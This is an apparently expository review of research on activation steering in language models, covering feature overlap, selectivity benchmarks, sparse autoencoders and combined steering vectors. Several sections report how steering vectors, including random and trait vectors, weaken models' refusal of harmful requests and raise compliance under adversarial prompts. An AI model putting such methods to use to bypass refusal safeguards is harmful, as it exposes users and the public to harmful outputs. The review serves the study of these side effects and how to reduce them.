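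The editing experiment adds less support than it seems to. At the last step, log-odds are an exact linear function of the activation, so the side effect on the log-odds of "King" against "king" equals the strength of the edit times a dot product. If nearly all such products are close to zero for uninteresting reasons, the side effects will be too. Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory covers only the final layer. Steering usually happens in the middle of the network, where nobody knows the read-outs in advance and the remaining layers are not linear.

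Languages are a harder test because they are related to one another. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight Germanic and Romance languages, which make 28 pairs, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Directions for pairs with no language in common were again mostly nearly orthogonal. Whitening alone could produce this, so the paper concentrates on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between the languages. For example, the Italian→Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

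Random vectors would not produce that pattern, so the remaining overlaps seem to reflect something about the languages. The edits shifted the log-odds of individual words in the intended direction, but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

### Minimising the expected damage

With more features than dimensions, no method can spare every other feature, but one can still look for the edit that does the least damage on average. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, set this up as an optimisation problem. Scale the activation h and the target direction d to length one. Then look for a new activation x, also of length one, that has a chosen similarity c to the target (d·x = c) and makes the following as small as possible:

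E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here f is the direction of a randomly chosen non-target feature, E is the average over all such features, and the matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Since nobody has a full list of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of hhᵀ over the model's activations h on reference text. This substitute heavily penalizes changes along directions in which ordinary activations are large. It gives little protection to features that rarely appear in the reference text, even ones a developer would consider important.

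The COAST method starts from an activation that meets the two constraints and improves it in small steps. If Σ is the same in all directions, the best solution is to rotate h towards d until their similarity reaches the required value. This simpler method, called Slerp, does not account for how features are arranged.

The experiments used steering to make four chat models comply with harmful requests, and measured how well the steered models still did on six short benchmarks. COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition did at the same rate of compliance. But vector addition also changes the length of the activation, which COAST does not. The comparison with Slerp, which preserves length too, is a better test of whether feature geometry matters. Averaged over a range of steering strengths, the results were:

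| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST and Slerp perform almost equally well, so most of the advantage over vector addition seems to come from rotating the activation instead of lengthening it, and little from the matrix Σ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Slerp did better in some cases because COAST sometimes took steps that were too large.

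They also report that in the Qwen model, the correlation between their measure of damage and accuracy on each benchmark was stronger than −0.9. However, the data points came from edits of different strengths. Stronger edits raise the measure and lower accuracy, so the size of the edit alone, without any information about feature geometry, might have correlated with accuracy about as strongly.

### Whether later layers respond to small changes

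The results so far show only how far read-outs move. A moved read-out may still have no effect if the rest of the network suppresses small disturbances. In theory, we should expect this suppression, because a network that computes with overlapping features has to stop the interference between them from building up, or its calculations would fail.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for such error correction by rotating activations at an early layer and measuring the change near the end of the network. Small rotations in any direction had almost no effect. The effect became large only beyond a certain angle, which depended on the direction.

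They then tested whether the network responds more to single features than to mixtures. They took candidate feature directions, such as gender and wealth, from contrast pairs and mixed them two at a time in different proportions. For each pair of directions, they fitted a formula that raises the push's component along each direction to a power p, then adds the results with a weight for each direction. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions is as effective as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push to have the same effect.

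In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions from contrast pairs and 2.28 for sparse autoencoder directions, against 2.03 for random directions. The result for contrast pairs held in five other models. So the networks respond differently to these directions than to arbitrary ones, but only modestly. At p = 2.4, a push split evenly between two features has to be only about 6% larger than a push along one feature to have the same effect. If the formula also held for a push spread evenly over 1,000 features, that push would have to be about 80% larger, which would be substantial protection against widely scattered interference, but the experiments tested only pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that the insensitivity to small changes may be a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

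If this damping is general, it weakens the alarming figure of 4α for random directions. A steering vector has to be strong enough to get past the damping on its own feature, while each of the other 65,000 features receives a push about 64 times smaller. Many of those pushes may well disappear. But the study does not extend this reassurance to closely related features, because it left out all pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more. (For vectors of length one, cosine similarity is the same as the dot product.)

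### Crowded features

Overlaps well above 0.1 are common in sparse autoencoders. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured them for features related to refusal. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.40. Among the same number of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.06. By the basic calculation, a push of 3 along a feature's direction would move the read-out of a neighbour at 0.40 by 1.2. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, so some of these neighbours may be parts of the same feature. Moving them together would then not count as a side effect.

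Khan and colleagues tested whether crowding predicts how hard a feature is to steer. For each feature, they found the smallest multiple of its direction that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They measured crowding as the feature's average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which requires only the autoencoder's weights. In that layer of Gemma 2 9B, more crowded features needed smaller multiples, with a rank correlation of −0.55 across 73 features. The neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features.

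Their explanation is that steering a feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours, which then help produce the refusal. Overlap would then be useful for control but would undermine the interpretation of the result, because part of the effect credited to one feature would come from its neighbours.

The strength of the relationship varied by model and layer. The correlation was at most −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared in the deepest layer tested in the smaller Gemma model. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict how strong a push the steerable features needed. All the experiments concerned refusal, and the program that counted refusals recognised only 57.5% of them. Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work, so it remains untested whether the features that are easiest to steer also disturb other behaviour the most.

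## A controlled test of whether concepts can be steered separately

To test whether an edit is selective, researchers need text labeled for several concepts, so that they can check how each edit affects all of them. Mueller and colleagues published such a test in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They first asked whether individual features seem to represent single concepts, and then whether steering a feature changes only the concept it seems to represent.

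### Sentences with known labels

A program generates the sentences from a grammar by filling in templates with words chosen at random from lists. Each sentence has labels for four concepts, with eleven possible values in total: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. There are 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

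Because the program chooses the values, the researchers could set how strongly two of them were correlated. In some versions of the training data, science sentences were positive no more often than others. In the other versions, the correlation between science and positivity increased, up to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a method that had learned to confuse the two would do worse on them.

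Mueller and colleagues used two language models, Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, which has over 2 billion. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the models' activations:

- ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total activity of the features but set no limit on how many are active
- Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k most active features (here 128) and set the rest to zero
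- SpADE, a design for concepts that straight directions separate poorly
- sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, so their features represent changes in a concept

For comparison, they also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and linear probes, which learn from the labels directly.

### Scores based on correlation

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether each concept value, such as "past tense", has a feature of its own. It is calculated by finding the feature whose activity correlates most strongly with each value on the training sentences, then averaging those features' correlations on the test sentences. Probes scored much higher than any SAE until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. SSAEs were among the best of the other methods, and their score stayed steady even at a correlation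 of 1.

Four other scores help explain why the MCC fell short of 1. They come from training classifiers to predict the concepts from all the features and recording how important each feature is to each prediction.

- **Disentanglement** is high if each feature matters for only one concept.
- **Completeness** is high if each concept depends on only one feature.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.
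- **Explicitness** is high if a very simple classifier is enough.

If pⱼ is the share of a feature's importance that belongs to concept j, the feature's disentanglement is

1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With two concepts, a feature that matters for only one of them scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the shares of one concept's importance across features.

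All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. So most features seemed to track one concept, while each concept was spread over several features. To estimate how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. The probes stopped improving much at about ten features for most SAEs, but were still improving at fifty for the ReLU SAEs.

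From these results, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective. They expected any failure to occur because one feature out of ten had too little effect on its concept, not because it also affected other concepts.

### Steering one feature at a time

For each concept value, the researchers took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation on the training sentences. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

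Call the change in the log-odds of value j, when one steers the feature for value i, Δᵢⱼ. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

The sums leave out all values of i's concept, since making a text more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity is low if a feature changes many concepts, and independence is low if many features change one concept. The table gives the average scores, with the highest individual score in brackets. The second column shows the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

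| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
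| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Each selectivity score divides the target effect by the sum of seven to nine other effects, so scores can exceed 1, and a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the effect went to the target. At 0.3, the off-target effects add up to 3.3 times the target effect, so each averages 0.4 to 0.5 times its size. An edit that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The lowest average selectivity in the table, 0.25, is only about twice that. The highest, 0.84, corresponds to an average off-target effect of about 15% of the target effect.

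The sum also counts some side effects twice. A shift towards the past tense raises the log-odds of "past" and lowers those of "present" by the same amount. So an edit that moved its target by 1 and tense by 0.5, and changed nothing else, would score 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Most people would probably call that edit more selective than its score indicates.

Even so, steering clearly had the intended effect and many unintended ones. Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity went up in four of the six comparisons. (At a correlation of 1 the damage was easier to see. Mueller and colleagues give an example in which they steered Gemma towards science after the words "Once upon a time". With an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, the story was about a girl with a genetic disorder. With one trained on data where science was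 always positive, the girl was also brave.)

The contrast with the high disentanglement scores may be smaller than it looks. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Mueller and colleagues' study, tested such scores on artificial representations of known quality. When each learned number mixed several true factors, the score should have stayed low, but it rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the ratio of learned numbers to factors grew from 1.5 to 10. An SAE has thousands of features for these eleven values, so some of the features Mueller and colleagues studied may have been mixtures. This would strengthen their advice not to infer selectivity from correlations, but weaken the more surprising claim that features can represent concepts separately and still not control them separately.

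### Edits that add up but are not selective

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether steering effects add up by steering two features at once, one for the concept they were measuring and one for an unrelated concept. They compared the resulting change in log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. R², which is 1 when the sum predicts the combined change perfectly, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and model they tested.

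This is consistent with the poor selectivity. In the earlier example, each edit changed both sentiment and tense, yet the effects added up exactly. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two concepts aren't necessarily independent just because their features don't interact. To establish independence, researchers have to check how each edit affects the other concept.

However, some of this additivity follows from how they measured it. They trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where the probes are too, so the effects of two edits on a linear probe have to add up almost exactly. The result is more informative for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, which edit the middle layer. But the residual stream is a sum, so the added vector reaches the final layer directly as well as through its effects on later layers. The direct part is additive even if the vector doesn't change what the later layers compute. Mueller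 and colleagues don't separate the two parts, so it's unclear how much the test reveals about the computation in those layers.

### Whether the test exaggerates the side effects

Five times a feature's maximum is far outside the range of normal activations, so a gentler edit might be more selective. But edit strength can't explain the SSAEs' low average selectivity of 0.29 to 0.50. Nothing lies between the edit and the probes, so halving the edit roughly halves both the intended effect and the side effects, and their ratio stays the same. Strength could matter for the other SAEs, because the later layers are not linear, but Mueller and colleagues report selectivity only at the highest strength.

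The probes are another possible source of error. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so the probes are unlikely to confuse tense with domain on ordinary sentences. This check is less informative about edited activations. A probe can give some weight to a direction that hardly varies across real sentences without losing accuracy. A very large edit along that direction would then change the probe's output, but the model might respond differently.

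The ReLU SAEs had the lowest selectivity overall, but roughly half of their features were active on a typical input, compared with fewer than 1% in the public SAEs. The ReLU results are therefore weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use. Top-K SAEs are closer to normal practice, and they had the highest average selectivity in all four settings. Mueller and colleagues give no selectivity scores for the public SAEs.

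Both models are small by current standards, and the text is artificial, with only four concepts. Selectivity did not consistently rise or fall from the smaller model to the larger one, but two models are too few to show a trend. Mueller and colleagues defend the simple text because it provides perfect labels. They wanted to learn when and why steering fails, and they leave measuring how often it fails to larger benchmarks. Four clearly labelled concepts may also be easier to separate than the thousands in ordinary text, which would make the failures more worrying. But SAEs trained on such narrow data may have learned worse features.

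Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They also studied Gemma 2 2B, but they used public SAEs and removed features instead of amplifying them, so no feature went beyond its normal range. They measured how each removal changed the model's logits rather than using probes, and tested whether removing the same feature in different contexts changed the logits in the same direction.

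Many of the features came from a search for those that control which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several directions. More than half fitted none of the categories, so the exact share depends on how strict the categories are.

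However, a feature can affect the logits inconsistently and still affect only one concept. Hoang and colleagues also looked at features that are active when the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. Copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits, so even a feature that affected only copying would not change the logits in a consistent direction. Their study makes it less likely that unpredictable effects come only from huge edits or faulty probes, but we can't infer from it how often an edit changes the wrong concept.

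### Features that detect a concept and features that control it

Perhaps Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. They chose the ones that correlated most with a concept in the input, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already found that such features are often poor at changing the output. (Mueller is the first author of the later study.)

Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens whose logits would rise most if the feature's direction were fed directly into the model's final matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to continue with a token from the list.

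Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in layer 8 responded strongly to words like "primary", but amplifying it either had no apparent effect or made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 had the opposite profile, with a high output score and an input score of zero. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

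Features that detect inputs were common in the first half of the network, and features that control outputs were common in the last third. Both scores were low in the middle. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs in Mueller and colleagues' test edit the middle layer, so they may have had few features that control outputs well.

Arad and colleagues use this distinction to defend SAE steering. SAEs had done much worse than simpler methods on *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling language models. Its overall score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs had scored 0.19 at layer 20 and 0.14 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues raised these scores to 0.55 and 0.47 by discarding features with output scores below 0.1. The best comparable method in the benchmark, which needs training data for each concept,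 had scored 0.63 and 0.40. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored far higher, at about 1.07.

Not all of the two- to threefold improvement they report comes from choosing better features. When they repeated the benchmark without discarding any features, SAEs already scored 0.29 at layer 20 and 0.39 at layer 31. Selecting features improved those scores by factors of 1.9 and only 1.2, respectively. Discarding a feature also removes the concept paired with it, so the final averages cover only concepts that had a suitable feature. The results are good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that one can find them with little computation. They don't show whether the steering is selective, because the benchmark doesn't check whether steering towards one concept changes others.

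To address this objection, Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time using gradients to find the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept's final-layer probe. The intended effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, and additivity stayed about the same. So features with more control over a concept were not more specific to it, at least in the layers they edited. Selecting for a large effect on one probe does not exclude features that also affect the others. This method also differs from Arad and colleagues' output score, which nobody has yet used to select features for this test.

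### Steering more than one feature per concept

Because each concept is spread over about ten features, steering one of them may change only a narrow part of the concept, such as positive adjectives. A larger push would then be needed for the same overall effect. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested a different remedy, which is to look for the concept's other features. Existing methods rank features by a statistical score and steer with the top ones. Liu and colleagues replaced some of these with lower-ranked features whose directions were close to those of the highest-ranked ones. The success rate rose in every combination of two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points.

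That supports the idea that useful features can have low scores, but Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency, not side effects on other concepts. If effects are as additive as Mueller and colleagues found, steering ten features together produces the sum of their individual side effects. These would partly cancel if each feature disturbed different concepts in different directions, but build up if all ten pushed one concept, such as tense, the same way. Mueller and colleagues' test could settle this, but they steered only the top feature for each concept.

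Other researchers try to build separation into the search for features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains SAEs with an extra penalty on the dot products between feature directions, which reduces their overlap by pushing them closer to right angles. But later layers can still use two orthogonal features for the same concept. *RAVEL* (2024) focuses on the effects of edits. Its tests include changing the country that a model assigns to Paris while leaving attributes such as its language and continent alone. It also introduces a method that extends distributed alignment search, the search for a rotation described earlier, to satisfy several such requirements at once. This method gave the best results on the benchmark with Llama 2 7B. However, researchers must decide in advance which concepts to protect and supply labelled examples of them, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

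## Side effects and combined edits in larger language models

An edit to a chat model can disturb much more than the four concepts in Mueller and colleagues' test. Several groups have focused on one side effect of practical importance, a change in how often the model complies with harmful requests.

### Trait vectors that change refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built steering vectors from contrast pairs for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. They added these vectors to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests, given either plainly or in one of two standard adversarial wordings.

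On plain requests, most vectors changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points, though a self-awareness vector raised it from 4% to 42% in one Qwen model. On adversarial requests, the effects ranged from a 50-point decrease in compliance to a 57-point increase. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how its vector would affect compliance. Sycophancy vectors generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more.

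Li and colleagues suspected that the trait vectors overlapped with each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If so, harmful compliance should rise when a vector points against the refusal direction and fall when it points along it. The table shows the results for the adversarial wording where the pattern was clearest. The correlation is between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and the change in compliance per unit of steering strength. The last two columns give the average size of that change before and after removing each vector's component along the refusal direction.

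| Model | Correlation | Average change (points) | After removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In the 3B model, steering hardly changed compliance, so there was little variation for overlap to explain. The other correlations are very high, although the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model. The pattern was the same for harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced false refusals, and a vector aligned with it sharply increased them.

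The relationship was steeper in larger models. In Qwen 32B, a cosine similarity of −0.1 corresponded to an increase of about 19 points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 in Qwen 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity doesn't measure length, and at the same angle, a longer steering vector pushes the activation further along the refusal direction. Longer steering vectors in the larger models could therefore also explain the trend.

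### Why removing the overlap helps so little

Across all the conditions, removing the overlap with the refusal direction typically reduced the side effect by only 15% to 25% in the models larger than 3B. If the overlap caused the whole side effect, removing it should have eliminated the effect.

The correlation can be high even if removing the refusal direction reduces the side effect only slightly. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is x₁ + 2x₂, and the refusal direction the researchers found captures only x₁. Suppose also that the trait vectors are all equally long, and that each changes x₂ twice as much as x₁. A vector that lowers x₁ by a and x₂ by 2a then lowers the tendency to refuse by 5a. Its cosine similarity with the x₁ direction predicts this side effect perfectly, but removing the x₁ part leaves 4a of the 5a. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that refusal depends on several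 directions, of which theirs is only one. They add that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to learn a better direction to remove. Their optimisation looks for a single direction whose removal from the steering vector restores refusal of harmful requests. It also limits how far the trait effect may change and how much more often the model may refuse harmless requests. Averaged over three traits and seven test conditions, the rates of harmful compliance were:

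| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on the traits, depending on the model. They also worked against three types of adversarial prompt not used in the optimisation. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a steering vector that weakens refusal is largely separable from the part that produces the trait.

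This is a good result for a developer, but it is weaker evidence about what the original vector contained, because removing a direction can also add something. For example, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the vector (1, 0) gives about (0.5, −0.5). The original vector left the second coordinate unchanged, but the new one lowers it. If that coordinate promoted compliance, the model would now refuse more often than it does without steering. Something like this may have happened in Qwen 7B, where compliance fell almost 9 points below the unsteered rate. The optimisation rewards such extra refusal, whereas a perfectly selective trait vector would have left the rate at 24.5%. So the method may partly cancel the side effect by adding a new push towards refusal.

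### Random directions also weaken refusal

Steering can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests even when the vector is unrelated to harm. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of models in random directions and found that this could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Sparse autoencoder features unrelated to harm had comparable effects. According to *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant to make a model write in JSON, a data format, also weaken refusal.

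Overlap with a single refusal direction is unlikely to explain the larger of these effects. Based on Li and colleagues' results for Qwen 7B, the typical overlap between random directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.016) corresponds to a change of about 2 points per unit of steering strength, with increases for half of the random directions and decreases for the other half. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and requests, and a long enough random vector could have a larger effect.

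Reversing a vector also tests whether its overlap with the refusal direction fully explains its effect on refusal. If it does, a vector that weakens refusal when added should strengthen it when subtracted, because subtraction reverses the overlap. This roughly happened in the Qwen models that Li and Kasneci tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, steering in either direction often raised compliance. On one set of adversarial prompts, compliance rose by 30 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5. These figures are averages over three traits, which may overlap with refusal in opposite ways, so they don't show whether overlap is the full explanation.

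Refusal may depend on several computations working together, and adding a large vector in almost any direction could disrupt one of them. If so, some of the extra compliance after trait steering would occur regardless of the trait vector's direction, and only a comparison with random vectors of the same length could show how much. But general disruption does not explain well why some trait vectors made models refuse more.

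### Side effects on other behaviour

Refusal is only one of the things that an edit can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured changes on 17 datasets in seven areas, including bias, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards one goal at a time, which was to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They call the side effects entanglement, and measure it over all the datasets outside the target area:

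entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Entanglement is 5 if one of 16 datasets changes by 20 points and the rest stay the same, and it is also 5 if all 16 change by 5 points. An improvement raises entanglement as much as a deterioration of the same size.

Reasoning was stable, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and normative judgment, which covers moral choices and political opinions, changed the most, with entanglement reaching above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Models became consistently more sycophantic when steered to answer harmful requests, but not always more biased or less moral. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

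Reasoning remained stable, which suggests that these side effects were not simply general damage. However, Siu and colleagues had excluded edits that greatly changed the model's output on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases reversed much of the increase, except when the target was bias.

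*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made models more robust to adversarial prompts but lowered their scores on several general benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe.

Whether an edit looks selective depends on which tests are run. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, their term for what earlier sections call selectivity. An edit should preserve general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that same related behaviour when the inputs are unusual. They tested this by steering four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests.

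By the first two standards, the edits did well. General abilities mostly survived, although one method cut Qwen 7B's accuracy on a knowledge test by 29 points. Before steering, 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plainly harmful requests were safe, and steering lowered that share by at most 10 points. With adversarial prompts, the share started at 55% and fell by 19 to 30 points. It also fell in the other three models under adversarial prompts, by 5 to 18 points. The result on plain requests was good partly because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

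One of the five methods makes the vector for false refusals orthogonal to the vector for justified ones, but safety under adversarial prompts still fell by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé attribute this to adversarial prompts disguising harmful requests so that their activations lie close to those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model comply with everything in that region therefore affects both. On this account, the model's failure to distinguish the two kinds of request contributes more to the problem than a mixed steering vector does.

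Side effects can also outnumber intended effects. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features, chose some of the features that short descriptions captured best, and amplified them one at a time on 7,906 X-ray studies. They then used a language model to check whether each report had changed in the intended way, in other ways, or both.

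At most 11.3% of the reports for any feature changed only in the intended way. About 35% of the reports did not change at all, and most of the others had unintended changes. In one example, the researchers amplified a feature described as immediate notification of findings by telephone. The edit added a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid around the lungs to the report, but no mention of a telephone call.

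Some of the unintended changes were reasonable. A report that gained a mention of fluid around the lungs also gained one of partially collapsed lung tissue, and the two often occur together. Other changes occurred because the original report was vague and the new one was more detailed. The judge's scores ran from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.1 counted as a change, so small differences could disqualify an otherwise clean edit. The choice of features may have mattered more. Bouzid and colleagues selected features by how well a description predicted when they were active, but Arad and colleagues had found that features chosen for what they detect are often poor at controlling the output.

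### Adding several vectors at once

A developer may want a model to answer in German, formally and briefly. The simplest way is to add a vector for each attribute. Mueller and colleagues found near-perfect additivity, which suggests that this should work, but they measured probe scores for two edits in artificial sentences.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier attempts at combining vectors, which gave mixed results. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) summed several vectors, injected the total at one layer, and found that the behaviours mostly disrupted each other. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) injected two vectors at different layers and succeeded, but only in a side experiment with one model.

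Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured how quickly the effect of summed vectors declines. They steered three models towards one, two or three attributes, either conversational tones (such as casual or expert) or personality traits (such as humour or deceptiveness). Their score is the geometric mean of the changes in the target attributes, each on a ten-point scale, and it is positive only if all of them improve. They compared summed vectors with their own method, ORBIT, which rotates the activation. It divides the activation into a part that lies in the subspace of the target attributes and a remainder. It then turns the first part towards a combined target without changing its length and leaves the remainder alone. An optional extra push strengthens attributes that are only weakly present. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

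| Attributes steered at once | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, summed vectors | 2.79 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| Tones, rotation | 3.00 | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| Traits, summed vectors | 2.32 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Traits, rotation | 3.34 | 1.76 | 0.94 |

Rotation did better but did not stop the decline. Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the poor results of summing to the geometry of the trait vectors. Some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others and dominated the sum. Others partly cancelled each other, such as those for concise and expert writing, which had a cosine similarity of −0.45. The task itself may cause part of that conflict, because it is hard to write something that is both very short and full of expert detail.

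Another cause is that the vectors in a combination had to share a limited total push, because Ghasemi and colleagues set each combination to the largest strength at which the text was still coherent. If the text stays coherent up to a total push of length 10, a single vector can use all of it, but three equal vectors at right angles can have a length of only 5.8 each. This limit would weaken each effect even if the features were completely independent. It probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since two vectors could still each have 71% of the length of a single vector, while the score for tones fell by more than three quarters.

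Ghasemi and colleagues measured coherence as well as the target attributes, and ran six short tests of general ability. With rotation, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's on most tests.

### Choosing the layer and strength for each vector

Kang and colleagues returned to plain addition in September 2026, suspecting that it had failed because researchers had used the wrong layers and strengths. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they first found a good layer and strength for each of three attributes: the language of the answer, compliance with harmful requests, and brevity. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. They then combined the vectors without further adjustment.

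They describe addition under these conditions as reliable, but the results depend on which attributes are paired. Combining language with harmful compliance scored higher than asking for both in the prompt in all four models. Combining language with brevity generally scored lower than prompting and varied more across languages. Combining all three attributes beat prompting in every model, but prompting was a weak baseline because the prompted models often refused the harmful requests. Kang and colleagues compared the combinations mainly with prompts rather than with each vector's effect alone, so high scores show that both effects can occur together but don't rule out one vector weakening the other.

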